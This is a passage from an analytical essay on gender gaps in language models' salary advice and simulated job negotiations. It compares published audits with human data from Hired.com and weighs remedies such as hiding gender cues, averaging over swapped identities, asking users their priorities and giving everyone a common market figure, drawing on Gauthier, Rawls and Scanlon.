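Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi then adjusted each model's threshold so that it chose women for half of the jobs. Most models still steered women towards lower-paid work, with a penalty of between 9 and 84 log points. At 84 log points, the jobs chosen for women paid about 57% less. One model, Llama 3, chose jobs for women that paid 15 log points more. These gaps compare different jobs, so they do not measure what women and men would receive for the same one.

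### Size

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models the role of hiring manager. They took 120 real résumés from 24 fields, changed only the name or pronouns, and asked in separate prompts how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what total pay to offer. The paper builds on a 2024 thesis and covers models from that period or earlier, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

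The models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated women as more qualified. All but GPT-4 and Gemini still offered women less pay. In the worst case, a woman was offered 89 cents for each dollar offered to a man. Across all fields, the gap was under 3 cents.

Gerszberg and colleagues compare these figures with the 84 cents that women working full-time in the United States earn for every dollar earned by men, and conclude that the models' gap is notably smaller. The comparison is unfair to human employers because the 84 cents also reflects differences in occupation and experience, whereas the models received the same résumé with a different name.

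A better benchmark is the gap between people with similar qualifications. Roussille cites estimates that this gap has stayed at around 10% in the United States for 30 years, and it was much smaller on Hired.com. The gaps in the table were measured in different ways, so only large differences between rows are informative.

| What was measured | Gap in men's favour |
|---|---|
| Requests on Hired.com, similar résumés | 2.9% ($3,830) |
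| Firms' bids on Hired.com, similar résumés | 2.2% |
| Final offers on Hired.com, similar résumés | 1.4% |
| Advice from older versions of ChatGPT (Geiger and colleagues) | About 1% |
| Salary targets from four newer models (Born and colleagues) | $1,594 to $15,915 |
| Offers from models as hiring managers, all fields | Under 3% |
| Offers from models as hiring managers, worst case | 11% |
| All full-time workers in the United States | 16% |

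Judging by the bids on Hired.com, the hiring-manager models were at most slightly fairer than human firms. The worst case comes from one small model, Mistral 7B, in one field and with one version of the prompt. The experiment tested more than 1,200 combinations of model, prompt, type of name and field, with only five résumés each, so the most extreme results would look bad partly by chance.

The gap in advice from older versions of ChatGPT was about a third the size of the human gap. The comparison is fairly close, since Geiger and colleagues also used a technology job in the San Francisco area. But their candidate was a recent graduate, and the gap on Hired.com was larger among people with more experience, so the gap among recent graduates there may have been smaller than 2.9%.

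The newer models vary too much for a single conclusion. In dollars, the smallest gap that Born and colleagues found, in Llama 3.3 70B, is about 40% of the gap in requests on Hired.com. The largest, in Claude Sonnet 4.6, is more than four times as large. Their study covers marketing managers and consultants rather than engineers, and gaps may differ between these jobs, but it is hard to see how both models could match the same population.

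### Conditions

The human gap in asking shrinks when people get fairly ordinary information, such as a statement that pay is negotiable or a median salary in the answer box. None of the three salary audits varied either of these, so they can't show whether the models' gaps would shrink too. Gerszberg and colleagues varied their prompts by asking for reasons or by invoking diversity and fairness, but neither change reduced the gap consistently.

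Salinas and colleagues ran the closest test, but it concerned purchases. Telling the models a car's book value made their offers nearly equal.

Even for salaries, a model could close the gap without behaving as people do. On Hired.com, women raised their requests and men left theirs alone, and neither group clustered at the suggested figure. A model shown a median of $130,000 might repeat that figure for every candidate. Its gap would also fall to zero, but because it had stopped distinguishing between candidates.

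A proper test would ask for a salary request under four conditions, for a woman and a man, with and without the median. If A is the average request, the change in the gap is

(A for women with median − A for women without) − (A for men with median − A for men without).

On Hired.com, this came to about 3.5% of salary, nearly all of it from the first bracket. A model that matches human negotiators would produce a similar total, split similarly between the brackets. The experimenter should use résumés from San Francisco engineers, because the human result comes from them. The experimenter should also repeat the test of the sentence about negotiable pay, using the jobs that Leibbrandt and List advertised.

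The human findings on negotiating for somebody else are harder to test in models. Gender gaps between human negotiators shrink when they represent another person, as a model always does when it bargains for a principal. But the human studies varied the negotiator's gender, while a prompt about a principal gives the gender of the person represented. To compare models with people, an experimenter would have to tell the model that it is a woman negotiating for a client of unstated gender.

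### The right gap for the wrong reason

A simulation can match the direction and size of the real salary gap between women and men and still be wrong about its cause. If women receive less because employers treat them differently, a model that instead lowers women's own demands can produce the same gap.

In the marketing manager's negotiation, an even split of the surplus between $100,000 and $140,000 gives a man $120,000. A biased employer might bargain with a woman as though its limit were $136,000, which gives her $118,000. A model might instead simulate a woman who would accept $96,000 and a fair employer who uses the true limit of $140,000, which also gives her $118,000.

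| | Employer treats her differently | She demands less |
|---|---|---|
| Salary at first | $118,000 | $118,000 |
| After she learns to hold out for $100,000 | $118,000 | $120,000 |
| After the employer no longer sees her gender | $120,000 | $118,000 |

The simulated salaries match the human ones, but the two would respond differently to attempts to change them. A company that relied on the simulation would pay for negotiation training, which would not help a woman who already had the right limit. It would also see no benefit in hiding candidates' gender, the only remedy that would have worked.

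No single persona effect can match all the human evidence, which supports different causes in different settings. Car dealers in Chicago charged Black testers more for identical behaviour, so the cause was treatment. The Australian survey also suggests treatment, since women asked as often as men but succeeded less, though they may have asked for different amounts or in different ways. On Hired.com, the gap in bids disappeared once Roussille took requests into account, so it came mostly from what candidates requested.

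What candidates ask for may also matter unusually much on Hired.com, because firms there see the candidate's request before they name a figure. Where employers make the first offer, they would have more room to treat men and women differently. Roussille contrasts her results with laboratory games by Exley, Niederle and Vesterlund (2020), in which pushing women to negotiate could leave them worse off.

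How people are treated can also lead them to demand less. Johnson and colleagues cite Amanatullah and Morris (2010), who traced women's less assertive bargaining to a fear of backlash and found that the gender difference was smaller when they negotiated for others. A woman who expects to be penalised for pushing hard may sensibly ask for less. If a model copies her caution when negotiating with software that would not penalise her, she still loses out because of a prejudice the software does not have.

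Simulations in which models play both sides may count the disadvantage twice. The salary audits found lower demands for women, and Gerszberg and colleagues found lower offers to women even when the prompt gave no demand. A candidate's agent might open lower because she is a woman, and the employer's agent might then reduce its offer further for the same reason. Firms on Hired.com did not make this second reduction, since their bids showed no gender gap when candidates asked for the same salary.

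Researchers can find the source of a simulated gender gap by telling only one side's agent the candidate's gender. If only the candidate's agent knows she is a woman, any gap comes from what that agent asks for, and if only the employer's agent knows, it comes from how that agent treats her. To show that the simulation matches human negotiators, the result would have to agree with a human study that also separates these two causes, such as the scripted car negotiations, but few such studies exist.

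### Flattened groups and gendered styles

Simulated negotiators can match a group's average behavior and still misrepresent its individual members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four language models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. When a model answered as a member of a group, its answers were often closer to what outsiders imagine members would say than to what members said. The answers also varied less than those of real members, which the researchers call flattening.

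They trace both problems to how developers train these models. Online text rarely states its author's identity, so when a phrase like "as a disabled woman" appears near an opinion, it may come from someone writing about the group. Training also rewards a model for producing likely answers, which favours the typical view over the range of views.

Flattening can make a small difference between groups look more consistent than it is. The meta-analysis found a gap of 0.20 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen man would do better than a randomly chosen woman about 56% of the time. If a model reproduced the same average gap but only a quarter of the human spread, the gap would be 0.80 of the model's standard deviations, and the man would do better 71% of the time. Something like this may have happened in the simulated ultimatum game, where the acceptance rates of women and men barely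 overlapped.

The gap between men's and women's requests also varies among groups of real candidates. Roussille's estimates for different kinds of candidates ranged from 8.5% in men's favour to 2.1% in women's. A simulation that took the average 2.9% off every woman's request would not reproduce the groups in which women asked for more than comparable men.

Stereotypes can also affect the style of a model's messages. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for short persuasive messages, such as a request that a coworker swap lunch shifts, and changed only whether the recipient was male or female. Another model compared the two versions on 19 features of style. All 13 models wrote warmer, more polite and more emotional messages to women, and more direct and goal-oriented ones to men. Human annotators who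 read one model's messages noticed the same difference.

GPT-5 had a significantly larger gap than GPT-4.1, so newer models were not clearly better. Pauli and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini reply in 16 languages. The pattern was similar in most languages, and its size did not correlate with an index of gender inequality in the countries where people speak them. If the model had been reproducing real differences between societies, some correlation would be likely. However, the prompts were always in English, and matching languages to countries is imprecise.

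Pauli and colleagues compare the pattern with research on how women and men speak, but their experiment varied who received the message and gave the sender no stated gender. When writing to women, the models used a style that researchers associate with women as speakers. The study had no human messages for comparison, and people may well write to women this way too, to some degree.

The difference could matter in a job negotiation. If an employer's agent wrote to a woman about belonging to the team and to a man about what the job pays, she would have less to bargain with, even if both received the same offer. Pauli and colleagues did not measure how recipients responded, and Vaccaro and colleagues' experiment with warm agents tested the style of the negotiator's own instructions. Neither study can show whether a warmer message would lead a woman to accept less.

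## Whether a simulated party should carry its group's bargaining disadvantages

Suppose women in the marketing manager's position really did settle for $117,000 where men got $120,000, and a model could simulate this accurately. Whether it should reproduce the $3,000 gap depends on how the result will be used. A researcher may want to predict what will happen, the candidate may want advice on what to request, and an AI system that settles terms by virtual bargaining has to determine what would be fair. A good reason to include the gap in a prediction may not justify including it in advice or in a standard of fairness.

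### Predicting a negotiation

If women and men get different results in real bargaining, a simulation that predicts the same result for both is wrong about at least one group. People who want to reduce the gap need a simulation that includes it. For example, a union can't learn whether published pay ranges would help women from a simulation in which women have no disadvantage to begin with.

The argument depends on evidence that the groups differ in the setting being simulated, and it is much weaker for predictions about one person. In the meta-analysis by Mazei and colleagues, men did better than women by about 0.20 standard deviations. With equal numbers of women and men, a gap of d standard deviations accounts for this share of the variation in results:

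d² / (d² + 4) = 0.04 / 4.04 ≈ 1%.

Adding gender to a forecast would reduce its typical error by only about 0.5%. A single fact specific to the candidate, such as a competing offer, would probably help far more.

A bigger problem arises when someone uses the prediction as a standard for what people should get. An employer might run the simulation, see that women settle for $117,000, and make that its standard offer to women. But a woman's willingness to accept a salary doesn't show that she should get it. That would follow only if she were accepting it under fair conditions, which an accurate prediction doesn't establish. The company's records would later show women earning $117,000, and the prediction would look more accurate because the employer had based its offers on it.

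Virtual bargaining makes this mistake easy because it is used both to predict how people will coordinate and, in the proposal by Levine and colleagues, to guide what AI systems should do. Most of the moral judgment in that proposal goes into deciding which conditions are suitable for an agreement.

### The case for giving women different advice

Someone who defends giving different advice to men and women can agree that equal work deserves equal pay. But advice has the narrower aim of helping one person do well in the world as it is. If women on average care more about flexible hours and risk more by asking for money, a model that knows only a user's gender will better guess what advice suits that user by taking gender into account. Giving a woman the advice that suits the average man would then serve her worse, even though it treats her equally.

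The evidence on risk is more troubling. Bowles, Babcock and Lai (2007), in *Social Incentives for Gender Differences in the Propensity to Initiate Negotiations*, ran four experiments on what happens to people who ask for more. In the first three, participants judged a candidate who either did or didn't try to negotiate, and in the fourth, participants took the candidate's place. Hannah Riley Bowles also co-authored the 2026 audit by Born and colleagues.

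| Participants analysed | What they saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 119 students | Résumé and interview notes for a bank internship | Asking hurt both sexes, but women more than twice as much |
| 236 adults | Transcript of an interview for a management post | Asking hurt women and had no significant effect on men |
| 247 adults | Video of the same interview | Men penalised only women for asking, while women penalised both sexes |
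| 341 adults | The same interview, from the candidate's side | Women were less inclined than men to ask a male manager, but not a female one |

Evaluators who watched the videos thought the women who asked were as competent as those who didn't. But they were less willing to work with the women who asked, because they found them less nice and more demanding. If a woman's future manager may react this way, a friend might well suggest that she ask for less.

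### Whether a lower target would protect her

Bowles and colleagues compared asking with not asking, whereas the chatbots' advice to women was to ask for somewhat less. In the transcript experiment, the penalty did not differ significantly between candidates who asked simply and those who argued assertively, but the experiment didn't test whether the size of the request matters. If the penalty is for asking at all, a woman who requests $126,000 instead of $130,000 still faces it and also gives up money.

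These results would most directly suggest advising people not to negotiate, but following that advice could lose them money. Bowles and colleagues cite an earlier study of graduating professional students, in which those who negotiated gained an average of 7.4% over their first offer. For someone offered $120,000, that is about $8,900 a year. The students chose whether to negotiate, so the figure may partly reflect that those who did had more room to ask for a raise in their offer.

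Even if a smaller request did reduce the danger, it would have to reduce it a lot. If the average gap in advice carried through to pay as gaps in requests did on Hired.com, following the lower advice would cost roughly $2,800 a year. At $120,000, the marketing manager is $20,000 above her reservation value. If the lower request carried no risk at all, the higher one would need a chance of at least

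2,800 / 20,000 = 14%

of costing her the job before the lower one became the better choice. If her next-best option were worth only $80,000, a risk of 7% would be enough. The right advice therefore depends heavily on her alternatives, and the prompts in the salary audits didn't mention any. On Hired.com, women who raised their requests received no fewer bids, which suggests that the risk there was small. In other workplaces the penalty could take a form that neither figure captures, such as a manager who is cold to her for years.

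A model can also give her $130,000 as the figure for the job, explain that some evaluators in experiments reacted badly to women who negotiated, and let her decide. If it lowers the figure without telling her, it takes that decision away from her. *Discrimination*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes such cases as paternalistic discrimination, where someone gives a person a supposed benefit because of a trait and without her consent. The standard example is a ban on women doing dangerous work, which sets back a woman's interest in running her own affairs even if it makes her safer.

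Disclosure also has drawbacks. The philosopher Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination can violate a person's deliberative freedom, which is her freedom to make decisions without always having to treat a trait such as her sex as a disadvantage. A chatbot that warns every woman about backlash whenever she mentions a salary would make her consider that disadvantage each time. The warnings might also discourage her from negotiating. In the fourth experiment, nervousness, not expected backlash, explained why women were less inclined to negotiate with a male manager. It seems better to offer the information when a user asks about risks, or to ask whether she wants it, than to hide it or repeat it to everyone.

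### Group averages and a user who can answer questions

The other half of the defence concerns what women want. Here Born and colleagues object that relying on group averages is statistical discrimination even when the averages are correct. Scholes distinguishes this kind of discrimination, which uses a group statistic as a proxy, from discrimination out of personal taste or prejudice. Lever (2016), in *Statistical Discrimination*, gives the example of an employer who turns away women young enough to have children because the employer expects them to take maternity leave. In *Differences that make a difference*, a well-qualified woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children urges an employer not to judge her by her group.

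Her complaint is more convincing if it is about relying on a user's group when the adviser could find out what she wants directly. Some generalising is reasonable, since an employer who prefers applicants with a degree also judges them by a group, and an adviser with no general knowledge would be useless. An employer may distrust an applicant who says she plans to stay for ten years, because she has a reason to say so whether or not it is true. A user has no such reason to mislead her own chatbot about whether she cares more about equity or remote work, so a one-sentence question leaves little need for a proxy.

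This fits Benjamin Eidelson's account of discrimination, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it. On his view, respecting someone as an equal includes making an effort to learn her interests and giving them the same weight as anyone else's. When a model infers a woman's priorities from her first name, that does not count as such an effort, even if the inference is correct.

The same entry discusses a restaurant owner who refuses to hire people of a certain race because his customers are racist. The refusal may be profitable, but it still seems discriminatory. An employer's agent that offers women less because women usually accept less is similar. The comparison works less well for a woman's own adviser, because the adviser would be responding to other people's prejudice for her benefit. The argument from penalties therefore needs a more careful answer than the argument from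 averages.

Another weakness of averages is that people's preferences partly reflect what they think they can get. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. A woman who has seen colleagues lose promotions after having children may stop wanting a promotion and start wanting short hours. Born and colleagues argue that workplace norms, expected caregiving and how much different arrangements set back a career all shape what people say they want. They cite a 2026 working paper by Amen Jalal, which suggests that gender differences in stated preferences for family-friendly terms shrink when people see the long-term effect on pay. At least part of the average difference may therefore come from missing information, which a chatbot could supply.

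Adaptive preferences still count. Circumstances shape men's ambitions too, and a woman who says she wants Fridays with her children should get help negotiating for Fridays. An adviser that overruled her because society had influenced her would be as paternalistic as one that lowered her target. Because her preferences may be adaptive, the adviser should show her what she would give up with each option before she chooses, but it should not choose for her based on what other women have settled for.

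### Gauthier's starting point

Deciding what is fair in a negotiation requires deciding whether the existing balance of power should count. An adviser doesn't face this question because they work within that balance.

David Gauthier is more willing than most philosophers to let bargaining settle what people owe each other. He argues that rational people would accept constraints on pursuing their own interests because everyone can do better by cooperating. But in *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejects two proposals for where bargaining should start: the outcome people would reach without cooperating, and the threat point, which reflects what each side could do to the other. His own starting point excludes gains that someone made by worsening another person's situation, a condition he calls the proviso.

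The starting point matters because unfairness in it "will be transmitted" to the outcome, as Lehning writes in *Right Constraints?*. Under the settlement formula, a worker whose reservation value is $6,000 too low loses $3,000 when both sides have equal bargaining power.

Under Gauthier's theory, the simulated woman's share depends on why she asks for less. If she asks for less only because she is timid, she gets the same as anyone else. His bargaining principle makes the smallest relative gain as large as possible, which here produces an even split of $120,000 regardless of how confidently anyone speaks.

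If she would accept $94,000 because of how others have treated her, the proviso determines whether the bargaining starts from that figure. If her last employer spread false rumours to stop rivals from hiring her, and so kept her at a lower salary, it gained by making her worse off. Gauthier would then have the bargaining start from $100,000, as though this had never happened. But if the employer merely paid her less than her male colleagues, the proviso might leave her at $94,000 and the settlement at $117,000. For Gauthier, the employer made her worse off only if she would have done better without it, and an underpaid job may still be better than no job. His theory would therefore remove some effects of discrimination from the simulated bargain and keep others.

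### Rawls and the trumpeter

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, goes further and denies that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice at all. He illustrates this with a puzzle from R. B. Braithwaite, who used game theory to divide evenings between two musicians who can hear each other play. Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke the piano. Matthew would rather both play at once than neither, while Luke prefers silence, so Matthew can threaten to play regardless. Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17.

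Rawls then replaces the trumpeter with a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether anyone else is playing. By the same analysis, the drummer could fairly play whenever he likes. Rawls concludes that something has gone wrong, because theories of bargaining take people's preferences and circumstances as given, and no calculation based on them can show that the starting point was fair. He adds that Amartya Sen finds a similar ethical defect in the Nash bargaining solution, the rule that Levine and colleagues use.

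A candidate who can't bear for the talks to break down is in the same position as Luke in Braithwaite's example. A simulation that accurately records her anxiety and gives the employer a larger share because of it would repeat Braithwaite's mistake.

Rawls's alternative is to imagine people choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own class, abilities, aims or place in society. They have "no basis for bargaining in the usual sense", because nobody can hold out for terms that favour herself without knowing who she is. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, cites a passage from Rawls's later book *Justice as Fairness*, where Rawls argues that fair conditions must also remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. Unlike Gauthier's proviso, this requirement would cover advantages gained without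 wronging anyone.

On this view, the simulated woman's lower request does not affect what is fair, even if real women would ask for the same amount. People behind the veil of ignorance might choose rules that allow salaries to differ, but they would have no reason to choose a rule that pays women less for the same job, since any of them might turn out to be a woman.

Rawls designed the veil of ignorance for choosing the principles that govern a society's main institutions, so an arbitrator can't use it alone to decide whether a marketing manager should earn $118,000 or $122,000. An AI system could use it to choose a general rule for setting pay, but would then need facts about the job to apply that rule.

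### What she could reasonably reject

In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, people know who they are. An act is wrong under his test, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, if it violates principles that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". An objection matters only if anybody in the same position would have it, so a person's individual tastes don't count.

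A woman could reasonably reject a principle that lets an AI system set a person's pay from what people of their gender usually accept. She can object that she would lose thousands of dollars a year because of how strangers behave. Without the principle, her employer would have to pay her more or spend time learning what she wants, but that is a much weaker objection, particularly if an AI system can ask her.

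A different principle would pay a woman what she requests. She would find that harder to reject if she made the request freely and with full information, which are Scanlon's two conditions. But women on Hired.com raised their requests once they saw the median, so their earlier requests were not fully informed. A woman who asks for little because she expects a penalty isn't choosing freely either, or at least not as freely as a man who expects none. A simulation that copies either kind of request shows what she would say under pressure or without the facts.

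The marketing manager's predicted consent is also weaker evidence than it seems that $105,500 is a fair offer. With little bargaining power, she might accept it because it is better than nothing, and she could still consistently say that nobody should have offered it.

### Parental leave and the limits of removing demographic facts

One response is to delete every demographic fact before the simulation starts, so that a servant and a despot moving a table become just two people moving a table. This works well when group membership affects only how hard someone bargains, but badly when membership is connected to a real need.

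Suppose a candidate is expecting a child, and paid leave would cost the employer $15,000 but be worth $25,000 to her. If nothing in the simulation reveals this, the result is the usual salary of $120,000 with no leave, and the two sides miss a joint gain of $10,000.

Putting the fact back in solves only part of the problem. The leave raises the surplus from $40,000 to $50,000, so an even split gives each side $25,000. Her salary would then be $100,000, because the leave alone puts her $25,000 above her reservation value. Both sides are $5,000 better off than without the leave. But because she needs the leave, she gives up $20,000 of salary for something that costs the employer $15,000, while a colleague who doesn't need it still earns $120,000.

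Rawls's veil solves this problem because it hides the parties' own circumstances but not general facts about society, including that some employees have children. Suppose one employee in ten needs the leave in a given year. Providing it costs an average of $1,500 per employee, and it is worth an average of $2,500 to someone who doesn't know whether she will need it. Everyone then has a reason to accept a salary of $118,500 with leave available, and the expectant mother gets the leave and nearly the same salary as before.

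Deleting the word "woman" from a prompt is therefore different from reasoning as though one might turn out to be any of the people affected. Deleting the word can produce a rule that looks neutral but suits only people without the need. Moreau calls such arrangements structural accommodations, meaning practices that treat a dominant group's circumstances as normal and make other people's needs look like exceptions. Philosophers also discuss indirect discrimination, as when an employer fires everyone shorter than 5 feet 10 inches and so dismisses far more women than men without considering their sex.

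Gender is a poor substitute for the need for parental leave, since many women never take it and some men do. If this candidate wants it known that she is expecting a child, the simulation should include that fact and can then leave out her gender.

### The feedback loop, link by link

A common worry is that biased advice reinforces itself. Women who are advised to ask for less would do so and earn less, and later models trained on data that include their lower pay would recommend even less. Born and colleagues warn more cautiously that repeated differences in advice could contribute to cumulative inequality, and they say that showing this would require behavioural and longitudinal studies.

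| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Models recommend lower salaries to women | Good for the versions tested, with gaps that vary greatly between models |
| Women adopt the lower figure | Indirect, from experiments on other kinds of advice |
| A lower request leads to lower pay | Fairly good, mainly from Hired.com |
| Lower starting pay persists | Plausible where raises are percentages, but nobody has traced it back to AI advice |
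| Lower pay leads later models to recommend less | None in these studies |

The last link would turn the chain of harm into a loop, but it requires actual salaries to reach the training data in a form that a model can connect with gender. Much of the training text about pay is probably older writing, general statistics and job advertisements, so new salaries may affect a model slowly or hardly at all.

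Even with every link in place, the gap need not spiral. Let s be the share of candidates who use AI advice, f the fraction of the advised gap they adopt, t the fraction of a gap in requests that reaches final pay, and w the gap in a model's advice divided by the gap in the pay data behind it. One trip round the loop multiplies a gap in advice by

k = s × f × t × w.

If k is below 1, the gap settles at 1/(1 − k) times the size it would have without the loop. The survey that Fortune described suggests 0.18 for s, the pension experiment 0.37 for f, and Hired.com about 0.5 for t. If models copied the gap in the data exactly, w would be 1, k would be about 0.03, and the loop would make the gap roughly 3% larger.

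These inputs come from different populations, so they serve only as an illustration. If every candidate used AI and followed its advice exactly, k would be 0.5 and the gap would double before levelling off. The gap would grow without limit only if models also exaggerated the gap in the data at least twofold. Exaggeration on that scale is possible, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a gap about four times as large as the one in requests on Hired.com, though for different jobs. It seems much less likely that every candidate would follow AI advice exactly.

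A model can also cause a slower kind of harm without a feedback loop. If pay became equal tomorrow, a model trained on decades of older text might keep recommending lower pay to women for some time. Some philosophers think discrimination is wrong because of its cumulative effect on disadvantaged groups. A difficulty for this view is that one person's contribution is usually tiny, but a company whose model answers millions of questions about pay can't easily claim that its contribution makes no difference.

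### Comparing the remedies

The proposals below are meant for models that give advice. A researcher who applied them to a prediction could remove the difference she wanted to study. The middle column assumes that, without them, a model would recommend $130,000 to a man and $126,000 to a woman.

| Remedy | Salary advice | A user who needs parental leave |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the cue | The same for both, at an unknown level | Depends on whether she mentions it |
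| Average over swapped identities | $128,000 for both | Leave moves towards the middle of everyone's list |
| Ask for the user's priorities | The gap may remain | Leave moves up her list |
| Give everyone the same market figure | The same published figure for both | No change |

A developer can easily hide the cue by removing names and pronouns before the model sees the question. But the advice may then be equally low for everyone. In the audit by Geiger and colleagues, candidates who gave no pronouns received the lowest recommendations of all. Removing names also leaves the rest of the question unchanged, and in the working paper on investment advice, most of the gender gap came from differences in how women and men worded their questions.

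Averaging means sending the question once as a woman and once as a man and combining the answers. It works even if the model's bias hasn't been removed. Covering two genders and four ethnicities takes eight queries instead of one. The method assumes that the right answer lies halfway between the two, but women might be getting the right figure and men an inflated one, or the reverse. Averaging can also distort priorities. If parental leave ranks third for women and fifteenth for men, everyone is told to put it ninth, which suits neither parents nor other users. And when a question involves a fact such as the user's pregnancy, switching the user's gender changes the question.

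Asking users about their priorities answers the objection to statistical discrimination most directly, because it replaces the group average with information from the user. It would probably help more with setting the negotiation agenda than with the salary figure. A woman's answers may still reflect low expectations, so the model should show what each term is worth before she ranks them. An auditor would also need to check that the model treats the same answers alike, because it might drop equity from a woman's list and keep it on a man's even when both put flexible hours first.

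A common market figure has the best evidence, since pre-filling the median salary on Hired.com closed the gap between women's and men's salary requests. The figure has to be the same for women and men in the same job, or it would recreate the gap. It also can't correct the underpayment of a whole occupation, because the median for that occupation would be low too.

These remedies address different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine some of them. A chatbot could give everyone the market figure for the job, ask what matters to them, and leave gender out unless the user raises it or wants to know about the risk of backlash. Born and colleagues also mention a system that deliberately counteracts stereotypes. It might, for instance, stress equity when it advises women. That could narrow the average gap, but it would again tell a woman what to want because of her sex. Showing every user the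 full list of terms, with an estimate of what each is worth, would bring equity to her attention without guessing anything about her.
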